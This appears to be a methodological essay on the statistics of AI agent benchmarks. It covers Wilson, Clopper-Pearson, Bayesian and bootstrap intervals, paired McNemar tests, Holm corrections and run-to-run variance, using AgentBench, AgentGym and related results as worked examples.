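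A Bayesian credible interval starts from a prior, an assumption about how likely each possible true rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the true rate has a Beta distribution after the test, with parameters 1 + *x* and 1 + *n* − *x*, and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. People often read confidence intervals this way too, although their 95% refers to how often the method's intervals would contain the true rate over repeated tests.

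The table gives all four intervals as percentages. An agent cannot score exactly 50% or 90% on 25 tasks, so those rows use 13 and 23 successes.

| Tasks completed | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 28–72 | 30–70 | 27–73 | 30–70 |
| 13 of 25 | 32–72 | 33–70 | 31–72 | 33–70 |
| 25 of 50 | 36–64 | 37–63 | 36–64 | 37–63 |
| 50 of 100 | 40–60 | 40–60 | 40–60 | 40–60 |
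| 100 of 200 | 43–57 | 43–57 | 43–57 | 43–57 |
| 150 of 300 | 44–56 | 44–56 | 44–56 | 44–56 |
| 18 of 20 | 77–103 | 70–97 | 68–99 | 70–97 |
| 23 of 25 | 81–103 | 75–98 | 74–99 | 75–98 |
| 45 of 50 | 82–98 | 79–96 | 78–97 | 79–96 |
| 90 of 100 | 84–96 | 83–94 | 82–95 | 83–94 |
| 180 of 200 | 86–94 | 85–93 | 85–94 | 85–93 |
| 270 of 300 | 87–93 | 86–93 | 86–93 | 86–93 |

The number of tasks matters much more than the choice of method. With 100 or more tasks, the four intervals differ by at most two points. With 10 successes in 20 tasks, even the best interval is 40 points wide. Researchers need about 385 tasks to estimate a rate near 50% to within five points. No environment in AgentBench or AgentGym has that many in its test set.

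### Twenty questions about films

Xi and colleagues grade the 20 questions in AgentGym's Movie environment pass/fail, and GPT-4-Turbo answered 19 correctly. The normal interval runs from 85% to 105%, which includes impossible success rates. Cutting it off at 100% would still leave the lower limit too high. The Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%, so a model that fails almost one film question in four could plausibly have got this score.

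AgentLM-70B and two Llama 2 models answered none of the 20 questions correctly. For these models, the normal interval runs from 0 to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%. The Wilson limit is plausible, because an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 20 questions in about 12% of tests (0.9²⁰). A 0 in this column is good evidence that an agent is bad at these questions, but it doesn't show that the agent can never answer one.

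A test of 20 tasks has only 21 possible scores, five percentage points apart, so we can calculate how often each interval contains an agent's true success rate. If the true rate is 95%, the agent gets all 20 tasks right in 36% of tests, and each time the normal interval shrinks to exactly 100% and misses the true rate. Overall, the normal interval contains the true rate in only 64% of tests, compared with 92% for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and 98% for the Clopper-Pearson interval.

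The Wilson interval is also an approximation, as the 92% shows. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) maps the coverage of several intervals, meaning how often they contain the true rate, for many combinations of sample size and true rate. The normal interval's coverage is consistently below 95%, and it is worst for small samples and high rates. Wilson's coverage is usually within 2.5 points of 95%, with a low of 89% for 11 items and a true rate of 95%. The paper's preferred interval is a relative of Wilson's called Agresti-Coull, whose coverage never falls below 92.5%. For a published table of agents, either would be a large improvement on the normal interval.

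### Graded rewards and answer F1

Graded rewards need a slightly different calculation, because the average reward doesn't determine how much the individual rewards vary. With the score *r* of every task and their mean *m*, we can calculate the sample variance and from it the standard error:

sample variance = [(*r*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*r*ₙ − *m*)²] / (*n* − 1)

standard error = √(sample variance / *n*)

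The same formulas work for answer F1 if the column is an average of per-question scores. For small samples, people commonly replace 1.96 with a slightly larger number from Student's *t* distribution, such as 2.09 for 20 tasks, because the variance is itself an estimate.

Papers on agents usually publish only the mean, but the mean is enough to limit how large the variance can be. If every score lies between 0 and 1, then *r*² is never larger than *r*, so the average of *r*² is at most *m*. The variance is the average of *r*² minus *m*², which gives

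variance ≤ *m* − *m*² = *m*(1 − *m*)

The variance reaches this limit when every task scores exactly 0 or 1. (The sample variance can be slightly larger, by 5% for 20 tasks, because it divides by *n* − 1.) So if we treat a graded score as a success rate, we get the largest standard error it could have. For GPT-4's graded columns in AgentBench, assuming that all the scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the F1 column averages over questions, the limits are as follows:

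| Environment | Tasks | Score | Largest standard error, in points | 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 20 | 74.5 | 9.7 | 19.1 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 50 | 16.6 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Knowledge graph (F1) | 150 | 58.8 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Web shopping | 200 | 61.1 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

We can also put *m* in place of *p* in the Wilson formula. The resulting interval is usually cautious and stays within the scale. For the card game, it runs from 53 to 88. When the individual scores are available, a more precise method is better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods on synthetic data and on samples from real benchmarks, with 15 to 100 items each. It recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results and a "logit-*t*" interval, a variant of the *t* method, for graded scores.

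### Is a graded reward more precise than a success rate?

At the same average, a graded reward can never have a larger variance than a success rate, because pass/fail scores have the largest variance possible. But an agent's average reward and its success rate on the same tasks are usually different numbers. Suppose the agent earns the full reward of 1 on a share *s* of the tasks, and its rewards on the others have mean *f* and variance *v*. Then

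variance of the graded reward = *s*(1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *s*)*v*

The success rate has a variance of *s*(1 − *s*). Partial credit makes the first term smaller than this, because it narrows the gap between successes and failures. The second term adds variance when failed runs earn different amounts of credit. The graded reward has the smaller standard error when *v* is less than *s* × *f* × (2 − *f*). An agent is most likely to meet this condition if it succeeds often and its failures all earn similar credit.

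Yao and colleagues tested WebShop's imitation-trained agent on 500 requests, and it had a success rate of 29.1% and a task score of 59.9. With one run per request, the standard error of the success rate is 2.0 points. The standard error of the task score could be between 1.1 points, if all failed purchases earned the same credit, and 2.2 points, if each earned either almost full credit or none. Failed purchases in WebShop typically meet some requirements and miss others, so the task score was probably more precise than the success rate.

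For weak agents, the success rate can have a smaller standard error than the progress rate. On AgentBoard's science experiments, Mistral-7b completed two of 90 tasks and had a progress rate of 15.8. The standard error is 1.6 points for its success rate and between 1.3 and 3.8 points for its progress rate. The success rate looks more precise mainly because it is close to 0, and any success rate that low has a small standard error.

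A standard error is also only informative when compared with the gaps between agents' scores. On AgentBoard's shopping tasks, partial credit brings the models' scores closer together, so the graded score would need a standard error about a fifth smaller than the success rate's to distinguish the models as well.

### Simulations of small tests

The normal interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is common in evaluations of language models, and several methodological papers recommend it. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it in simulations where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each of the 80,000 simulated tests, they calculated several kinds of interval and checked whether each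 contained the true rate. They ran the procedure five times.

With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time. It did worse in smaller tests. The set-up is simple enough that we can also calculate the interval's average coverage exactly, and it is about 50% for 3 questions, 77% for 10 and 85% for 20. Much of the shortfall comes from perfect scores and scores of 0, which give an interval with no width. If all true rates are equally likely, so are all *n* + 1 possible numbers of successes, and these two scores make up half of all tests with 3 questions, 10% with 20 and 2% with 100.

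The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended coverage at all four sizes. This part of the experiment was an easy test for the Bayesian interval, because its prior was the same uniform distribution that had produced the true rates, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true rates concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%. The Bayesian intervals became too wide, which is safer than being too narrow, and the effect shrank as the number of questions grew. The Wilson interval doesn't use a prior, so its good results in the main experiment are more persuasive.

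The same problems appear in real data. In a 20-question tool-use test by the software company LangChain, models spell out strings of letters with 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the models' normal intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problems on a mathematics competition with 15 questions.

They don't set a number of tasks above which the normal interval becomes safe, because the number depends on the true rate and on how the tasks relate to each other. They argue that the better intervals are just as easy to calculate and do no worse on large test sets, so researchers have little reason to risk using the normal one.

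### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

Many researchers use the bootstrap when they don't want to assume a bell curve. In its simplest form, which *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes, a computer draws *n* results at random from the *n* observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It repeats this at least a thousand times, and the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those means. The method works for almost any metric, but *Spark-LLM-Eval* notes that it can be biased when samples are small or scores are skewed.

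In the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, the bootstrap's coverage was about as poor as the normal interval's, even with 10,000 resamples, because resampling can't produce a kind of result that didn't occur in the original test. If an agent failed all 20 film questions, every resample also contains 20 failures, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. With 19 correct answers, the bootstrap gives an interval from 85% to 100%, almost the same as the normal interval cut off at 100%. For pass/fail results, both methods treat the observed rate as if it were the true one, and more resamples don't correct that error.

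Arawjo reaches a similar conclusion for tests with fewer than 100 items, and advises against using the bootstrap at that size. Most versions of the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow in nearly every case. A "smooth" version had adequate coverage for graded scores, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew.

The bootstrap seems most useful for metrics that aren't simple averages, and Bowyer and colleagues tested one of these as well. Pooled F1 is a ratio of totals, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply to it directly. They report that the developers of Llama 3 left out confidence intervals for such metrics for this reason. A standard approximation called the delta method gives

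standard error of pooled F1 ≈ √(*F*(1 − *F*)(2 − *F*) / (*a* + *g*))

where *F* is the pooled F1, *a* is the total number of answers the agent gave and *g* is the total number of correct answers. It still relies on a bell curve, so it has the same weakness in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues instead put a uniform prior on the shares of true and false positives and negatives, drew many possible sets of shares from the resulting distribution and calculated F1 for each. The resulting intervals had close to the right coverage, while the bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

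Both calculations treat each answer as independent, which doesn't suit AgentBench's knowledge graph task well, because an agent that misunderstands a question with ten correct answers may get all ten wrong. Averaging scores by question avoids this problem.

### When tasks resemble each other

Tasks are also not always independent of each other. The Movie environment originally had 20 questions. Xi and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo to write more, bringing the total to 238, and then chose 20 for the test. If several of those 20 are variations on one original question, an agent that can't answer one will probably fail the others too.

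Related tasks provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If each group contains *k* tasks and the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose 20 questions form five groups of four with a correlation of 0.5. The factor is then 2.5, so the 20 questions provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones. The real correlation in the Movie environment is unknown.

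Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions. The usual correction, clustered standard errors, still gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate difficulty for each group had the right coverage at every test size.

### The published intervals of General AgentBench

Li and colleagues are unusual in publishing bootstrap results for the small samples in their own benchmark, General AgentBench. They give a "typical" 95% interval width and a range of bootstrap standard errors across models for six of the benchmark's seven parts. The last two columns below are calculated from the models' published scores, using the formula for success rates. All widths and standard errors are in points.

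| Benchmark | Tasks | Published interval width | Published standard error | Standard error if all three runs count as separate tasks | Standard error with one run per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 49–50 | 4–8 | 2–5 | 2.7–4.1 | 4.6–7.0 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 50 | about 18 | 2–4 | 3.1–4.1 | 5.3–7.1 |
| MCP-Bench (tool use) | 52 | 2–7 | 1–3 | 3.6–3.9 | 6.2–6.8 |
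| MathHay (mathematics in long documents) | 75 | 11–14 | 1–3 | 2.8–3.3 | 4.9–5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79 | 1–9 | 1–3 | 1.6–3.2 | 2.7–5.6 |
| BrowseComp (web searches) | 124 | 10–12 | 1–2 | 1.0–2.3 | 1.8–4.0 |

Li and colleagues call the published figures widths but write them with a plus-or-minus sign, so it is unclear whether they mean the whole interval or half of it. The whole interval should be about four times the standard error, and half of it about twice. The published figure is roughly twice the standard error for SWE-Bench Verified but at least five times for BrowseComp, which fits neither reading.

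The published standard errors also look too small. Running every task three times reduces only the uncertainty from an agent's results varying between runs of the same task. The right standard error therefore lies between the last two columns, depending on how much results vary from run to run. For every benchmark except MCP-Bench, the published range is close to the lower of the two. That would be right only if two runs of the same task were no more alike than runs of two different tasks, which is very unlikely because some bugs are much harder than others. The bootstrap may have treated 50 tasks with three runs each as 150 separate tasks, although Li and colleagues describe resampling over tasks.

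MCP-Bench's published standard errors are lower still. Li and colleagues say they resampled pass/fail outcomes, but errors this low would be easier to explain if they had resampled graded scores, which can vary much less.

They conclude from the narrow standard errors that the trends in their results reflect real differences between models rather than sampling noise. That may well be true of the largest differences, but the published figures make small differences look more certain than they are. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56% on the SWE-Bench sample. For a single run of 50 tasks, the Wilson interval for that score is 42% to 69%.

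### Does a fixed benchmark have any sampling error?

A sceptic could object that none of this applies to a benchmark such as AgentBench. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all 50 household tasks in the test set, so its score of 78.0 on that set is exact.

The objection is correct if the claim is only about those 50 tasks. Statisticians have a standard formula for this situation, which Li and colleagues use in another part of their paper. When researchers draw *n* tasks at random from a fixed collection of *N*, without repeats, they can multiply the standard error by the finite population correction:

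√((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1))

If *n* is a tenth of *N*, the correction reduces the standard error by about 5%, and if *n* is half of *N*, by about 29%. If the test includes the whole collection, the standard error is 0, and the only chance variation left is in the agent's behaviour from one run to the next.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes a model's error on the items in a benchmark from its expected error on new items from the population that the benchmark is assumed to represent. Researchers measure the first, but when they use a benchmark to choose a model, they are usually interested in the second. For a claim about household tasks in general, rather than the 50 tested, *N* is effectively unlimited and the correction disappears.

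The distinction matters for AgentGym's Academia environment, which has 20 questions about computer science papers, all of them in the test set. If an agent answered all 20 correctly, the correction would put its standard error at 0. That is right for those 20 questions, but it doesn't mean the agent can answer any question about a computer science paper. The Wilson interval, 84% to 100%, is a much better guide to how it would do on new questions.

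A better version of the objection is that designers rarely draw tasks at random, so the test set isn't a random sample from any well-defined population. The interval then describes how much the score might have changed if they had chosen other tasks of the same kind. Deliberately spreading tasks over different types can make the score a little more stable than the formula suggests. But the interval doesn't account for bias from choosing unusually difficult tasks.

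## When one agent's higher score shows a real difference

An interval around a single score doesn't directly show whether one agent is better than another. In AgentGym's web shopping column, AgentEvol, the agent that Xi and colleagues trained on its own successful runs, completed 153 of 200 purchases. The agent it started from, which had only imitated the smaller set of demonstrations, completed 133. Their 95% Wilson intervals, 70% to 82% and 60% to 73%, overlap, but the evidence for a real difference is stronger than the overlap suggests.

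### Why overlapping intervals mislead

When chance affects two scores independently, it rarely pushes one far up and the other far down in the same test. The variances of the two scores add, and their standard errors do not:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The two agents' scores have standard errors of 3.0 and 3.3 points, so the standard error of their difference is 4.5 points. The 95% interval for the ten-point gap runs from about 1 to 19 points and excludes zero. The *p*-value, 0.03, is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two agents were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05.

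Checking whether two agents' 95% intervals overlap is too strict a test, because it amounts to adding the standard errors (3.0 + 3.3 = 6.3). If both agents have the same standard error, their intervals separate only when the gap between their scores exceeds 3.9 standard errors, but a gap of 2.8 is already significant. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on household health surveys, explains that intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference, but overlapping intervals don't rule one out. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the belief that they do as a common misreading.

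Readers who have only a chart of intervals can check whether narrower, 84% intervals overlap. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that this check comes closest to a test at the 0.05 level. Calculating the interval for the difference itself is easier.

### What pairing adds

The formula above treats the two agents as if they had taken separate tests. In most tables they attempt the same tasks, and a hard task tends to be hard for both. If the test set happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task:

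paired standard error = √(variance of the per-task differences / *n*)

This is equal to

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *ρ* × SE_A × SE_B)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' scores across tasks. The more the agents agree about which tasks are easy, the smaller the standard error.

Suppose agent A completes 30 of 50 tasks and agent B completes 24. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 9.9 points, so the 12-point lead could easily be due to chance. The table shows three sets of results that give these same totals.

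| | Nearly the same tasks | Much overlap | Little relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Only A succeeds | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| Only B succeeds | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Neither succeeds | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Paired standard error, in points | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| *p*-value (McNemar's exact test) | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

A published table would show 60% and 48% in all three cases. A's lead is significant only in the first case, where A completes every task that B completes and six more.

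### McNemar's exact test

The *p*-values in the last row come from a test that Quinn McNemar proposed in 1947. It ignores the tasks on which the agents had the same result, because these don't favour either one. If the agents are equally good, each remaining task is equally likely to go to A or B, like the toss of a coin. With *m* such tasks, of which the more successful agent wins *k*,

*p* = 2 × [C(*m*, *k*) + C(*m*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*m*, *m*)] / 2^*m*

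where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from *m*, and *p* is capped at 1. In the middle case A wins eight of ten, so *p* = 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or 0.11.

For any pass/fail column, the formula gives *p* = 0.06 for five wins to none and 0.03 for six to none. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) points out that the smallest significant result is therefore six disagreements that all go the same way. A lead of fewer than six tasks can never be significant on this test, however many tasks the column contains.

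A common approximation compares (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) with a chi-square distribution, where *b* and *c* are the two agents' wins. For five wins to none it gives *p* = 0.03, so whether the result counts as significant depends on the test used. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well language models can find the decisive mistake in 126 failed agent runs, used the exact test because the exact and approximate *p*-values fell on opposite sides of 0.05. The two tests can also disagree on large test sets. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a pair of models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, with *p* = 0.049 on the approximate test and 0.054 on the exact one.

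The exact test is more cautious, perhaps too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and loses less power. With this version, five wins to none would be significant. Any of the three tests is defensible if researchers choose it before seeing the results, but a conclusion that depends on which test they chose is still weak.

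The CatchBench results also show that, when agents are compared run by run, a smaller lead can be better supported than a larger one. GPT-5.5 found the decisive mistake in 45.2% of the runs. It leads Qwen3-32B by 10.3 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 21.4, and Gemini by 9.5 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 17.5. The widths of the intervals imply that GPT-5.5's results differed from Gemini's on roughly 27 runs and from Qwen3-32B's on roughly 52, which the scores alone don't show.

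Pairing works only on tasks that both agents attempted. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that 21.4% of Gemini's reports met expert standards, compared with 9.5% of those by o3 and Claude. However, it also reports that on the 70 prompts with grades for all three agents, no pair differed significantly and the disagreements were evenly split. If so, the three agents had equal rates on those 70 prompts, and Gemini's lead must have come from prompts that lacked grades for at least one agent.

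### Paired intervals for graded scores

The paired standard error applies directly to graded rewards and per-question F1 scores, so they need no special test. Suppose A's average reward over 20 tasks is 0.06 higher than B's, and the per-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√20, or 0.034, and the 95% interval is 0.06 ± 2.09 × 0.034, or about −0.01 to 0.13. If each agent's own rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3, an unpaired interval would be well over twice as wide.

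For graded scores, Kotawala recommends a paired bootstrap, which resamples tasks and keeps both agents' results on each task together. This suits large test sets, but with 20 tasks the *t* interval above is safer because the bootstrap is less reliable in small samples. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Earth-science agents, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Qwen3.5-35B in tool use by 19.3 points over 403 tasks, with an interval from 17.2 to 21.4 when tasks were bootstrapped. With 50 tasks the interval would have been about three times as wide, but a lead of that size would probably still have been clear.

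Zhao and colleagues use Wilcoxon's signed-rank test for one of their graded measures. It ranks the per-task differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones have the higher ranks. A few extreme tasks affect this test less than they affect an average, but it doesn't test the average in the table.

### Miller's advice and the number of tasks

Much of the current practice in language-model evaluation follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which applies methods other sciences have long used for experiments. When two models answer the same questions, Miller calls paired analysis a "free" reduction in variance and recommends reporting each difference with its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores.

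Suppose a model called Dreadnought scores 3.1 points higher than another called Galleon in coding and 2.7 points higher in multilingual mathematics, but 2.5 points lower on a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. A reader who counts wins would choose Dreadnought. But only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, because the 5,000-problem test is the largest of the three and measures the difference most precisely.

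Miller also gives a formula for planning. Power is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when one of a given size, *δ*, really exists. To reach 80% power at the 0.05 level, researchers need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the per-task differences / *δ*²

With a variance of 1/9, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. That variance doesn't match the example's assumptions. Miller assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives a variance of 1/12 and 727 questions. A variance of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of 1/3. The advice still holds for agents, because pass/fail results vary more. If two agents disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a difference of three points takes about 1,700 tasks.

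Solving the formula for the difference gives the smallest difference that a test set of fixed size can detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 standard errors. The table gives this difference in percentage points for pass/fail results at the 0.05 level, with one run per task and independent tasks. The unpaired column assumes success rates centred on 50% and uses a normal approximation. The paired columns use McNemar's exact test.

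| Tasks | Unpaired | Paired, agents disagree on 20% of tasks | Paired, the weaker agent never wins a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 | out of reach | 37 |
| 50 | 28 | 18 | 15 |
| 200 | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 4 | 0.8 |

With 20 tasks and 20% disagreement, the agents differ on about four tasks, so they usually can't reach the required six. The last column is a best case that real agents seldom match. Smaller differences are detectable when success rates are far from 50%. For example, the unpaired figure for 200 tasks falls to about 8 points when the rates are near 90%. All these figures are true differences that a test would usually find. They aren't thresholds for an observed gap, which is significant if it is at least about two standard errors.

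The share of disagreements varies a lot between comparisons. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares versions of video question-answering systems. Giving a system extra evidence changed whether it was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, so a 3.0-point gain from extra evidence was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames. Small test sets are therefore better suited to comparing two versions of one agent than to comparing agents from different companies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than those detectable without it.

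Kotawala applied the same calculation to 40 comparisons between five open models on four language tests. All seven gaps of two points or less were too small for the tests to detect reliably, and all 23 gaps above five points were large enough. The paired analysis typically needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one. (Kotawala describes Miller's planning formula as unpaired, but Miller derives it for paired differences.)

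Related tasks can undo much of this gain. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, the models in fourth and fifth place are 6.6 points apart. Detecting this gap would take 432 questions if all the questions were independent. But the gap comes mostly from a few subjects, and Kotawala calculates that allowing for this raises the required number to 13,621, more than the test contains.

A high score can also make improvement impossible to demonstrate. Sethi tested methods for correcting a model's answers on 60 arithmetic problems, of which the model already solved 56. Even a method that repaired all four mistakes would have reached only *p* = 0.125. In AgentGym's Movie environment, GPT-4-Turbo scored 19 of 20. A perfect agent would lead by only one task, and no paired test on those 20 tasks could show that it is better.

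### AgentEvol and the larger imitation baseline

Xi and colleagues write that AgentEvol "outperforms" a stronger baseline "on most tasks and environments". The baseline learned by imitating all 14,485 demonstrations in the larger set, whereas AgentEvol started from 6,130. The 2025 conference version renames the method AgentStar and repeats the claim.

Nine of the eleven columns are success rates, so we can convert them into counts. The unpaired intervals below use Robert Newcombe's method, which combines the two agents' Wilson limits. The unpaired *p*-values come from Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate samples. The last column gives the lowest *p*-value that McNemar's exact test could produce if we had the result of every task.

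| Environment | AgentEvol | Baseline | Difference, in points | 95% interval | *p*, unpaired | Lowest possible *p*, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 | +55 | 27 to 74 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| Household | 176 of 200 | 166 of 200 | +5 | −2 to 12 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| To-do list | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 | +5 | −23 to 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Crafting | 64 of 100 | 60 of 100 | +4 | −9 to 17 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
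| Web shopping | 153 of 200 | 147 of 200 | +3 | −5 to 11 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Database | 18 of 200 | 17 of 200 | +0.5 | −5 to 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Maze | 3 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 0 | −20 to 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Weather | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 | −20 | −45 to 9 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Wordle | 3 of 25 | 9 of 25 | −24 | −45 to 0 | 0.095 | 0.03 |

The other two columns report graded scores, but the averages still limit how large the standard errors can be. In BabyAI, AgentEvol leads by 8.5 points, and the widest possible interval runs from about −3 to 20. In ScienceWorld, it trails by 36.5 points, and even the widest possible interval, −46 to −27, is far from zero.

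AgentEvol scores higher than the baseline in seven columns, ties in one and scores lower in three, so "most" correctly describes the scores. But only two of the differences are significant in an unpaired test, with AgentEvol better at the questions about films and the baseline better at the science experiments. The Wordle result is borderline, like the one in CatchBench, with *p* = 0.047 in an approximate test and 0.095 in the exact test.

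Results for each task could settle whether AgentEvol's lead is significant in some of the other columns. In the household environment, its ten-task lead would be significant if it failed at most five tasks that the baseline completed. That is plausible for two agents trained from the same model on overlapping demonstrations. In web shopping, it would have to complete every purchase that the baseline completed, which is much less likely. The to-do list, crafting and database leads are all smaller than six tasks, so they could not be significant whatever the results for each task. For BabyAI, the individual rewards would allow a paired interval, which might be much narrower than the unpaired one.

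The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two agents are equally good. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses a stricter rule, treating two conditions as equivalent only if a 90% interval for their difference lies entirely within five points of zero. In the database column, the scores differ by only one task out of 200, but the unpaired 90% interval runs from about −4.1 to 5.1 points, so it narrowly fails the test.

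### Eleven columns and the Holm correction

A test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good agents. With eleven independent columns, the chance of at least one such false finding is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. Exact tests have a somewhat lower rate when the test sets are small, but a reader who scans a table for its largest gap could still easily mistake chance for a real difference.

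The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, whether or not the columns are independent. We sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05/11, the second with 0.05/10, the third with 0.05/9 and so on. We stop at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold and count only those before it as significant.

For AgentEvol, ScienceWorld has the smallest *p*-value, far below its threshold of 0.0045. The film questions are next, with a *p*-value of 0.0004 against a threshold of 0.005. Wordle is third and fails, since even the approximate *p*-value of 0.047 is well above its threshold of 0.0056. After the correction, only the differences on ScienceWorld and the film questions remain significant.

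The correction makes small columns even less informative. To pass the first step with McNemar's exact test, an agent needs at least nine wins and no losses, which is a 45-point lead in a column with 20 tasks. The correction affects larger tests too. Kotawala found that correcting for 40 comparisons with the simpler Bonferroni method, which divides 0.05 by the total number of comparisons for every comparison, roughly doubles the number of questions needed.

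The number of comparisons to count depends on the claim. It is eleven, one per column, when AgentEvol is compared with a single baseline that Xi and colleagues had singled out as the one to beat. But their table has 13 agents, which makes 78 pairs and 858 comparisons across the eleven columns. A reader who picks out a striking pair after seeing the results has in effect made all 858 comparisons. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* avoids the ambiguity by fixing its measures and its rule for what counts as a finding before the main runs, then applying the Holm correction within each measure.

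Zhao and colleagues publish 138 comparisons with their intervals, apply no correction for multiple comparisons, and draw no conclusion from whether an interval excludes zero. Among their eight best models, 3 of the 28 pairwise intervals exclude zero, and we would expect one or two to do so if all eight were equally good. This is a reasonable way to publish measurements, but readers who want to name a winner have to make the correction themselves.

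### Leads in the same direction

Several small leads, none of them significant alone, can be convincing together if they all favour the same agent. Testing each column separately misses this. A sign test checks for it by treating each column as a coin toss and leaving out ties. AgentEvol has seven wins and three losses, which gives *p* = 0.34, so two equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven about 34% of the time. With ten decided columns, an agent would need at least nine wins for the difference to be significant.

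A smaller experiment provides stronger support. Xi and colleagues repeated the training with two other base models and tested them in four environments (web shopping, household, BabyAI and crafting). Together with the main results for those environments, AgentEvol leads in 11 of 12 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, *p* would be 0.006. But each environment appears three times with the same test tasks, so an advantage on a particular set of 200 purchases can count three times. AgentEvol also already led in these four environments in the main results, and they don't include science experiments, Wordle or weather. The repeated leads make it more likely that the method helps in those four environments, but they provide little evidence about the other seven.

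The sign test, like the voting rules, ignores the size of each lead. An agent that leads by half a point in nine environments and trails by 36 points in a tenth would pass it, although most users would prefer the other agent. The test also treats results from hand-picked and partly overlapping environments as independent coin tosses.

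## How scores change between runs and between test setups

The comparisons so far have treated each task's result as fixed. If Xi and colleagues had tested AgentEvol again on the same 200 purchase requests, some results would probably have been different, and a new prompt might have changed more of them. A score can change because researchers choose other tasks, because the agent acts differently when it repeats a task, or because researchers change the setup, meaning the prompt, the tools, the step limit and the scoring code.

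### More tasks or more runs

An agent has its own chance of success on each task, perhaps 0.95 on an easy one and 0.5 on one that it solves every other time. Let *B* be the variance of these chances between tasks and *W* the average variance between runs of the same task. If researchers draw *n* tasks at random and run each one *k* times, then

variance of the average score = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*n* × *k*)

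For pass/fail results, *B* + *W* equals *p*(1 − *p*), so with one run per task we get the usual standard error of a success rate. That standard error already accounts for chance within a run.

Extra runs reduce only the second term. The table gives the standard error in points for an agent with a success rate of 50%, *B* = 0.15 and *W* = 0.10.

| Tasks | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 10 runs each | Unlimited runs |
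|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

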